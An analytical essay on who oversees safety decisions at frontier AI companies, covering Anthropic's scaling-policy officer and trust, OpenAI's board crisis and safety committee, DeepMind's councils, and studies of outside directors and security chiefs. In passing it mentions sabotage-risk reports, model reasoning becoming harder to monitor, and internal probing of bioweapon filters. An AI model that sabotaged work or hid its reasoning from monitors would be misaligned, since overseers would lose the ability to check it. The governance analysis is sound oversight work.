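A more worrying gap opened after Kaplan took over. Anthropic uses filters, which it calls classifiers, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

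It is unclear whether this broke the policy. The version in force at the start allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users, as long as Anthropic set criteria for choosing those users and had other controls that protected equally well. But the episode is still a problem for the argument from familiarity, because either an officer with deep knowledge of the company missed a gap in one of its most important safeguards for eleven months, or people who knew the company well accepted a very large exception.

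Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 Risk Report. So in both episodes the insiders were willing to publish embarrassing facts, and the doubts are about what they noticed and how they judged it.

### Dropping the promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite is a harder test, because the officer helped loosen a rule that could have stopped the company's research. Under the earlier policy, if Anthropic could not protect a model well enough from theft, it would pause training any model at least as capable. If no temporary measure worked, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Version 3 removed this promise, and Kaplan publicly defended the change.

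The promise had included an exception from the start. Williams and Freund report that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, expected the change to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, he acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always been able to revise the policy.

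Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the stricter requirements alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest of its security levels "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

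The thresholds had also proved less clear than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The trial's results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

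Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund largely accept that reasoning and think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep promises it would not follow in practice.

Williams and Freund still see drawbacks to Anthropic's change. Releasing a model in breach of a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and a real pause would have convincingly signaled danger. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk but supports release would not have the same effect. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on its competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing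 for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

The timing of version 3 also raises a question about the officer's role. Under the earlier policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would have required stronger security and a detailed argument that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

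Although it had narrowly avoided having to, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model. The higher threshold may also be a better guide to when AI research becomes dangerous. But the CEO and the officer both propose the definition of a threshold and make the final judgement about it. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the definition again, adding that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been.

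Kaplan's knowledge as a founder was clearly useful, because he had watched the company struggle with its tests and security and could see that the old promises might not hold. An outsider might have defended an unworkable rule for longer. But even someone who accepts every reason for dropping the promise could want another person to have argued for it, because Kaplan was giving up a restriction on research he helped lead. An officer with no research role might have reached the same conclusion and asked for board approval of risky releases in return.

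### Checks that bypass the officer

Anthropic has several ways to learn of the officer's mistakes. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one director must receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so the officer cannot easily hide one. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

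These rules help an employee who sees a breach, but they help less when the employee thinks a release is reckless and the CEO and the officer followed every step. Version 3 made this situation more likely by turning several firm commitments into recommendations for the industry or goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking the policy.

Internal review covers more of the substance, and at least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report in full. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial of the process, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by two named colleagues and another by METR. Colleagues are well placed to notice a technical mistake, but they work for the company whose plans they are judging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)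 also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which is hardly an independent reviewer.

An outside organisation also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right.

External review of the Risk Reports does the most to restore independence, since the reviewers must have no financial or close personal ties to the company. However, Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report both covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. Here too, Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold.

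Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. This partly solves the problem, because the officer no longer controls whether an outsider looks at the work. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but the CEO and the officer have already approved it by then. A critical review could embarrass them and influence the next decision, but it might come too late for the current one. Anthropic has said it wants to move the review earlier, and it has also begun to let METR staff work inside the company.

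Anthropic still assesses much of its own safety work. In October 2026 it announced that it had reached one of its public safety goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built the system and compared it with the bounty results itself. The result may be sound, and the bounty gave Anthropic an outside standard to meet. But Williams and Freund warned that this kind of self-assessment would mean Anthropic was "grading its own homework".

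### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind divides similar work between committees. In April 2025 it described an AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which assesses the company's research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the other council.

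Under the company's February 2025 safety framework, when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability, a body such as one of these councils or a Google-wide compliance council must approve the plan for dealing with it. Before a general release of a model that has reached such a level, the body must also accept the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough.

Legg resembles Kaplan in his technical reputation and long history with his company. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so executives at the parent company can overrule him even though he is a founder. Ibrahim was hired from outside in 2018, joining from the online education company Coursera after an earlier career at Intel. She runs operations, so she has less personal stake in any particular research project than a chief scientist would. By 2025, though, she was no longer really an outsider,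 having spent seven years as one of the company's top executives.

A committee with such different members should be harder for one research leader to dominate. But it also makes responsibility harder to trace, because outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, argued for caution. Google DeepMind has published little about disagreements within its councils, whereas Anthropic's lapses are at least on record.

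## Outside directors, in public companies and on AI company boards

All the leaders Google DeepMind has named for its safety councils are its own executives. By contrast, rules from 2002 and 2003 require most companies on American stock exchanges to give a majority of board seats to outside directors, who do not work for the company. Those rules let economists measure how outside directors affect a company's performance. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found that companies did better after adding outside directors if it was easy for outsiders to learn what they needed to judge the company, and worse if it was hard.

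### When the law forced companies to add outsiders

Simply comparing companies with many outside directors to those with few would be misleading. A company in trouble may appoint outsiders to reassure investors, and the outsiders then appear to have caused the trouble. A successful chief executive may use the goodwill to fill the board with friends, which makes friendly boards look good.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, offered a way around this problem. It required listed companies to fill the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, entirely with independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required an independent majority on the whole board. In 2000, 36% of the companies in the study did not have fully independent audit committees. By 2005, these companies had raised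 their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than similar companies that already complied. Because the law caused that extra increase, the increase should have little to do with how well each company was doing.

Duchin and colleagues measured information cost using stock analysts' forecasts of companies' earnings. They counted the analysts who followed each company, and measured how far the average forecast missed the actual earnings and how much the analysts disagreed. If few analysts follow a company, and their forecasts are inaccurate and vary widely, an outside director will presumably find the company hard to understand too. The researchers combined the three measures into an index from 1 (low information cost) to 3 (high).

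An earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), gives effect sizes, which may have changed before publication. The table shows the estimated effect of raising outsiders' share of a board by ten percentage points, about one seat on a typical board of ten.

| Information cost | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Share return, 2000 to 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (1) | +2.9 points | +19% | +88 points |
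| Medium (2) | −0.5 points | −6% | +9 points |
| High (3) | −3.9 points | −31% | −69 points |

Return on assets is operating profit as a share of the company's assets, and it averaged about 15% in 2000. Tobin's Q is the ratio of the company's market value to the book value of its assets. In the middle row, only the effect on Q is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The figures for return on assets come from a short equation, in which C is the information index:

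*effect on return on assets = (0.629 − 0.340 × C) × increase in the outsiders' share*

For a company with C = 1 and an increase of 0.10, the effect is 2.89 percentage points. It falls to zero when C is about 1.85 and is negative above that. Across all companies the gains and losses roughly cancel, which may explain why earlier researchers struggled to find any effect of outside directors.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. One new director on a board of ten probably does not add 88 percentage points to a company's share return. When Duchin and colleagues repeated the analysis without using the legal change, the benefit to return on assets at companies that are easy for outsiders to understand was only about a sixth as large. They think the smaller figure is wrong because it mixes cause and effect, but a sceptic could reply that their preferred method exaggerates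 the benefit. The draft's equation also has no separate term for how hard-to-understand companies performed regardless of board changes. The period began near the peak of the dot-com boom, and if those companies fell further in the crash for other reasons, part of that fall would look like an effect of their new directors.

Companies seem to have understood the trade-off before the law changed. In 1996, outsiders held about 62% of board seats at companies where information was easy to get and 55% where it was hard to get. By 2005, they held 71% and 69%. Their share rose most at the companies where, on these estimates, outsiders did the most harm.

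A more basic limit for AI is that the study measured profit and share value, not safety. By those measures, a director who stopped a profitable but dangerous product would appear to have hurt performance unless the disaster would have happened within five years. Most of the directors in the study also answered to shareholders, so even if they were independent of the chief executive, they were not independent of investors, who may want faster releases than the chief executive does.

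The mechanism is more likely to carry over to AI companies than the numbers. A director who does not understand the company cannot tell a good objection from a bad one. That director might delay a safe model, which mostly costs money, or accept a false reassurance about a dangerous one, which could be far worse.

### Why insiders may tell an outside board less

Directors also get most of their information from the people they supervise. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) models this problem mathematically.

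In the model, a board chooses the size of a project, *s*. The best size depends on two facts. Insiders learn the first, *a*, in their ordinary work. Outsiders can learn the second, *p*, by applying their general expertise to the company, but this takes effort. Profit falls with the square of the distance from the best size:

*profit = highest possible profit − (s − (a + p))²*

Insiders like running something large, so they would choose *a + p + b*, where *b* is their bias. If they know both *a* and *p* and make the decision, the company loses *b²*. Letting outsiders decide removes the bias but loses some of the information, because insiders have a reason to exaggerate *a* to get a larger project. Outsiders know this and discount what they hear, so insiders can't convey the exact figure even when they want to.

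Suppose that *b* is 3 and everyone knows *p*. Leaving the decision to insiders then costs 9. If insiders tell the board nothing, outsiders have to guess *a*, and their average loss is its variance. With a standard deviation of 5 the loss is 25, and shareholders do better under insiders. With a standard deviation of 2 the loss is only 4, and outsiders should decide. (These numbers are invented, and in the full model insiders pass on part of what they know.)

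Control of the board also affects how hard outsiders work to inform themselves. Insiders who control a board will not delegate a decision to outsiders who know nothing about it, so outsiders must learn about the issue to have influence. If outsiders control the board, they can decide without that knowledge. Adding more outsiders can reduce their effort further, since each may leave the studying to the others.

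For an AI company, *s* could stand for the speed at which it trains and releases models, and *b* for how much faster the company wants to go than would be good for the public. That bias may be large, because the company collects the revenue from an early release while everyone shares the risk. If it is large enough, outsiders should have control even if they understand much less than insiders. This is a better argument for outsiders than anything in the share-price evidence, but it assumes that the outsiders want what is good for the public, whereas in the original model they want what is good for shareholders.

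Harris and Raviv also discuss experiments by other economists in which outsiders knew nothing about the projects but could veto them. The average project lost money, so an outsider with no other information had good reason to veto. But the groups usually accepted the good projects and rejected the bad ones. Presumably the insiders knew they would get nothing unless the outsiders could trust them.

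An AI board could use the same approach. If directors refuse every model above a certain threshold until staff show that it is safe, staff have a strong reason to explain their reasoning. The threat to refuse is less believable for an ordinary release, because directors expect it to be profitable and fairly harmless.

### Directors who leave early or stay long

Outside directors can also leave when the company needs them most. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Stulz summarises his research with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Angie Low on outside directors who left unexpectedly. Afterwards, their companies had worse profits and share returns. They were also more likely to suffer an extreme fall in share price, have to correct their accounts and face shareholder lawsuits.

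According to Stulz, directors resign to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work that a crisis brings. The pattern alone does not prove that they saw the trouble coming, since losing a good director might itself do some damage. But if he is right, a career elsewhere makes it easier for an outside director to risk offending the chief executive, and also easier to leave quietly instead. A resignation does much more for safety if the director explains it publicly.

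Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary, in *Zombie Board* (2018), found that company value and profits first rose with the average tenure of the outside directors and then fell. They suggest that directors learn on the job for some years, but that the harm from closeness to management eventually outweighs the benefit of more experience. As a check, they looked at directors' sudden deaths. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure towards the best level, and to fall when it moved the average away.

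Most AI companies are too young to have that second problem. Their boards have more often lost directors who hadn't had time to learn much.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board can have and dismissed the chief executive, but the decision lasted less than a week.

The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, so Microsoft and other investors had no vote. Of its six members, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders had only half the votes, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman. On 17 November Sutskever joined them in removing Altman, and the board announced that Altman "was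 not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Sam Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If her account is accurate, the directors had governed for some time with poor information. Altman said he strongly disagreed with it.

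Some of what the outsiders did know came from insiders. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had written them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, with much of the material coming from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. This suggests that outsiders can't fully replace insiders. These outsiders were independent enough to act, but they needed senior employees to tell them what was happening and one of those employees to vote with them.

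They were badly prepared for the reaction. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. By 22 November, Altman was returning as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

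The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

The crisis is useful evidence about a board's authority, although it is not an example of a board trying to stop a dangerous model. The directors had a legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not sustain the decision once the staff and the main investor opposed it. A better explanation might have helped, but the directors could not easily have questioned the staff beforehand without alerting Altman, which made good evidence even harder to get.

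A narrower power, such as the power to delay a model, might have served them better. Few employees would leave because a board delayed one model by a month, and a board that regularly delayed models would have to learn how the company tests them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to supervise the safety testing of models and delay a launch until the company dealt with any concerns, according to Fortune (2024). Until then, Altman had been a member of the committee, and it could only make recommendations.

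Its chair, Zico Kolter, had joined the board the month before. He runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI (2024) cited his research on AI safety and on ways to test how robust models are. Although he comes from outside the company, he can therefore read a test report without a manager to interpret it.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 moved the committee slightly further from the business, to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it gets about safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that these rights appear in an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and that Kolter and Bonta are the only people it names. It would probably be hard for OpenAI to move Kolter to another job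 unnoticed, as it did with its first head of preparedness.

It is less clear how the committee has used its power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's announcements about the delay to Astra did not mention a decision by the committee. A delay that directors arrange privately can protect people just as well as a public one, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the committee is using its power.

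Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, knows OpenAI from the inside because he led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked on testing frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job, so the government will lose some of his expertise.

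Christiano's case shows how hard it is to define an outsider. He would not count as independent in the data that Duchin and colleagues used, which exclude all former employees. He would pass the stock exchange test, which excludes only people who worked for the company in the previous three years. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in 2024, so he has probably had a closer view than most people of how two competing companies handle safety.

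In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The rest of the membership is less certain. In September 2024 the other members were D'Angelo, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. The committee still had four members in November 2025, including Nakasone. If nobody has left since, Christiano is the fifth. The OpenAI Foundation has also announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, are joining OpenAI's boards, but it is unclear whether either will work on safety.

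The committee's expertise helps only if bad news reaches it. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of a disputed event, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press.

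Still, two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and one had studied why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. A director would want to hear about both subjects directly from staff. The company put its safety teams under its research leadership in July 2026, so the committee is also one of the few places where a safety researcher could send a warning without going through those leaders, and a frightened researcher is less likely to send one.

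### The directors whom Anthropic's trust chooses

Anthropic gives outsiders power over who sits on its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic value but carry the right to elect directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the number of these directors was to grow, with increases tied to dates and to the amount of money Anthropic raised.

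Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders'. Its directors may therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, though the law does not require them to. This partly answers the objection that an outside director just represents investors.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Anthropic's trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions, though in practice it would have to do so mainly through those directors. The company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees object, they can press their directors to vote against the plan. Anthropic's share prospectus confirms that the trustees can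 generally remove directors as well as elect them.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), the trust's directors held only three of the six filled seats on Anthropic's board in early October 2026, short of a majority. They were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps left, probably because of a conflict of interest. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors with preferred shares had elected.

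That made three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. In a tie, the chief executive normally has the deciding vote. If the trust's directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie. But directors do not always vote in blocs, and the trust could have fixed the problem at any time by filling the seat.

Even before Kreps left, the trust's directors may have held a majority for at most a few months. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment in early 2026, the board had six members, and Narasimhan was not among them.

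The trust's membership has also changed quickly. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, was its chair in October 2026. Earlier, the trust appointed Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude.

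Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined the trust in January 2026 and left later that year for a job at Anthropic. A trustee who might want to work at the company has a reason to avoid annoying its managers, even without owning shares, though Cuéllar may have been impartial until he left. OpenAI's researchers face similar pressure every day, and the trust exists partly to provide oversight free of it. A rule making trustees wait a year or two before taking a job at the company would help.

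Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its appointments mostly support that view. Bernanke is an expert on institutions that fail suddenly, and Narasimhan runs a company that has to show regulators its products are safe before selling them. Both kinds of experience are valuable, and David Robinson complained that OpenAI's staff had too little of them. But neither man could be expected to notice on his own that a biology test had left out a standard way to bring out a model's full ability.

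The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes the committee but does not mention any power to delay models. OpenAI's equivalent has at least two people who have done AI safety research, whereas Anthropic's relies on two experienced executives. But Anthropic's directors have full votes on the company's own board, which neither Kolter nor Christiano has.

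Going public will change some of this. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from several rules on independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that nominates directors. So a structure meant to protect the company's mission from investors has also let an insider take a job that the usual rules reserve for outsiders. The trust still chooses the directors it elects, which limits the harm.

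Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put growing pressure on the whole arrangement. Anthropic began presenting the sale to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. A director who delays a model after the sale will see the share price react within minutes.

### How expensive safety information is

Once its shares trade, Anthropic will probably look relatively easy for an outsider to judge on the measures that Duchin and colleagues used. KSL puts its expected value at $1.5 trillion, and dozens of analysts will want to follow a company of that size.

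But those analysts will be forecasting earnings. They will not know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and their forecasts could be accurate even in the quarter before a disaster. A safety version of the index might count the outside groups with good access to a model before release, compare their predictions of its abilities with later results, and measure how much the groups disagree. Nobody has built such an index, so any statement about an AI company's information cost is a judgement.

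Outside directors seem to be at a serious disadvantage on technical questions. A director who saw Astra's biology score with refusals counted only one way would have had no reason to suspect that counting them another way gave a very different result. Staff found the faulty protein test by reading transcripts, which few directors have time to do. The most worrying models may also be ones the company uses internally before anyone outside can try them.

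However, some of the information directors lack is unknown to everyone. Christiano, an expert with unusual access, is still very unsure when AI will be able to fully automate AI research. He cites an OpenAI prediction that this might be possible within 18 months, but his own estimate runs from several months to several years. Duchin and colleagues distinguish such general uncertainty from information that insiders have and outsiders lack. Only the second puts an outsider at a disadvantage. Where nobody knows the answer, the decision depends more on how much risk to accept, and an insider with shares in the company has no special claim to make that choice.

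Other questions are easy to ask and fairly easy to answer. A director can ask which traffic Anthropic's biological weapons filters do not cover without understanding how the filters work, and the answer could have revealed the gap on the contractor platforms. It also takes little technical knowledge to ask whether staff finished the tests on time, who objected to a release, or how long an alarm went unanswered. Outsiders can add most on questions like these, which Duchin and colleagues would expect them to handle well and which insiders may have stopped asking.

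Companies could also make it easier for outside directors to answer the harder questions. Kolter's right to attend meetings helps, since directors learn more from hearing an argument develop than from reading its conclusion. Directors could receive the raw results and written dissents along with the recommendation, and they could hire a few technical staff who report only to them. Those staff would address the main problem in Harris and Raviv's model, because the board would no longer depend on managers for everything it knows. Evaluators who work inside the company, such as those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, could serve a similar purpose if they reported to directors as well as to managers.

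Timing matters as much as access. If a Risk Report reaches Anthropic's directors after a release, it can no longer affect the decision to release the model. OpenAI's committee can delay a launch, so it has a reason to learn about a model beforehand.

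## Security chiefs hired from outside

Most companies hire their chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting their systems and data, from outside. Unlike an outside director, who oversees a company part-time and depends on managers for information, a CISO works there every day. The job is also more like an AI risk leader's than a director's is, because a CISO judges technical dangers that few colleagues fully understand and sometimes has to tell people who want to launch a product that it is not ready.

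### How common outside hiring is

*The Chief Information Security Officer* (Karanja and Rosso, 2017) covers 55 appointments of security chiefs, found by searching for press releases from 2010 to 2014. *The Impact of CISO Appointment Announcements on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2022) covers 37 more at listed companies, mostly from 2017 to 2019. The recruitment firm Marlin Hawk tracked the careers of 470 security chiefs for its *Third annual Global CISO Report Identifies significant shifts in hiring* (2022).

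| Source | Period | Security chiefs | Hired from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karanja and Rosso | 2010 to 2014 | 55 | 80% |
| Ford and colleagues | 2012 to 2019 | 37 | 84% |
| Marlin Hawk | 2022 | 470 | about 62% |

Press releases probably exaggerate the share of outsiders, because companies have more reason to announce an outside hire than an internal promotion. Powerful posts also seem to be overrepresented. Of the 55 CISOs in the earliest sample, 27 reported directly to the chief executive. *2024 Global Chief Information Security Officer Organization and Compensation Survey* (Aiello, McGinnis and colleagues, 2024) found that only 14% of the security chiefs it surveyed around the world did. The true share of outsiders is therefore likely to be closer to 62% than to 80%, which is still a clear majority.

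Companies fill some other senior jobs from inside more often. At the largest American companies, insiders took 65% of the finance chief posts that changed hands in 2025, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Looking to land a CFO role*. One likely reason is that finance departments have had generations to train successors, while many companies have only recently created a security chief post. Of the 55 appointments that Karanja and Rosso found, 35 were to new positions, so there was no previous CISO whose deputy could be promoted. Even in 2024, only 53% of the security chiefs whom Aiello and colleagues surveyed agreed that they had an internal successor at least as good as anyone on the market. Barnes (2026), in *CISO Continuity Risk*, takes this as a sign that many internal candidates are not ready to lead in a crisis.

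If companies hire outsiders mainly because they lack good internal candidates, the practice is weak evidence that outsiders do the job better. The evidence is even weaker for frontier AI companies, because most people who know how to test a frontier model work at one of these companies or for one of the few outside organisations that test models. OpenAI or Anthropic may well have better internal candidates than a retailer had for its first CISO.

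### Target after its breach

Companies also hire outsiders because they want change. Karanja and Rosso draw on research about "change agents", people whose job is to alter how an organisation works. An outsider brings a fresh look and independence, because they do not know the company's traditions and politics and owe nothing to any group inside it.

The American retailer Target is the best-known example of a company hiring its security chief from outside. In 2013 hackers put malicious software on its checkout tills and stole the details of more than 40 million payment cards, along with personal data on 70 million customers. Target spent $148 million dealing with the breach. Its chief executive resigned, as did its chief information officer (CIO), who ran its technology. In 2014 the company hired its first chief information security officer (CISO), from outside, to manage its technology risks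 and prevent another breach.

An outsider had obvious advantages at that point. A promoted insider might have helped build the systems that failed, or had friends who did, and would have had to explain to customers why the next few years would be different. Hiring from outside showed customers that Target was changing something. But a company gets that benefit from the announcement itself, whether or not the new CISO is any good.

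Target also created the post, replaced its top executives and spent a great deal of money at the same time, so even a clear improvement in its security would not show that hiring the CISO from outside made a difference. The same problem affects the wider sample. Only 11 of the 55 CISOs were insiders, so outsiders must have filled at least 24 of the 35 new posts. New posts also tended to come with more authority, with 20 of the 35 reporting to the chief executive, compared with 6 of the 19 existing ones.

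Whom a security chief reports to could matter as much as who is hired. Karanja and Rosso point out that a CISO who reports to the CIO may hesitate to reveal flaws that make the CIO look bad. OpenAI's safety teams, which report to a research executive, face a similar temptation, and so would an outside hire. Companies outside AI appear to be moving security chiefs away from this arrangement. In Heidrick & Struggles' *2025 Global Chief Information Security Officer Compensation Survey* (2026), 42% of security chiefs reported to the chief executive, three times the share a year earlier. A change in who answered the survey probably explains part of the increase.

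Karanja and Rosso leave open whether hiring a CISO makes a company more secure at all.

### What investors made of the appointments

Ford and colleagues tried to measure the value of these appointments from share prices. For each company, they first estimated how its shares normally moved with the market over 120 trading days. They then compared the actual return around the announcement with the return they would have expected:

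*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its usual return when the market does not move. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%. The share's expected return is then 1.2%, so if it rises by 2%, its abnormal return is 0.8%. The researchers added up the abnormal returns for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after.

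The average was 0.77% across all 37 appointments, 1.28% for the six insiders and 0.67% for the 31 outsiders. Ford and colleagues mention a possible reason from earlier research on CIOs: investors may prefer someone who already knows the business and its managers and can start work at once.

The difference is far too uncertain to support that explanation. Judging from the published figures, a typical announcement's return differed from the average by about 2.2 percentage points. With only six insiders, their average could easily be off by 0.9 points, which is more than the gap of 0.61. The evidence for the overall effect is also weak, because the researchers tried ten periods around the announcement and concentrated on the one with the highest average, which was the only one to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

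Even a precise result would still be weak evidence about security. Investors reacted within a day or so, before most of the new CISOs could have changed anything. They also had to guess the breach risk over a CISO's whole career from a press release.

A rough calculation suggests that investors were reacting partly to something other than a lower risk of breaches. Several earlier studies that Ford and colleagues cite found that a company's shares fell by between 1% and just over 3% in the days around a breach. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a breach that costs it 2% of its value. Its expected loss is 0.2% a year. A CISO who halved the risk for four years would save shareholders about 0.4%, roughly half the average gain the study found. The rest could be noise, or investors may have seen the appointment as a sign of good management in general.

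Shareholders also bear only part of the harm from a breach. Target's customers had their data stolen, but the share price reflects that harm only to the extent that they sue or shop elsewhere. The gap between the total harm and shareholders' losses is much larger for AI, where the public shares the risk.

### Time in the post and time at the company

The closest evidence on actual security is about chief information officers (CIOs), who in many companies are responsible for security as well as the rest of the technology. In *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches*, Smith, Tadesse and Vincent (2021) collected by hand the career details of CIOs at large American companies in the S&P 500. They found that the likelihood of a breach varied with how long the CIO had held the post and how long they had been at the company.

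According to a summary by Istari, a cybersecurity company, firms were less likely to suffer a breach if their CIO had served longer as CIO, but more likely if the CIO had spent a long time at the company in other roles. Firms also had fewer breaches if their CIO had past experience in technology or sat on other companies' boards.

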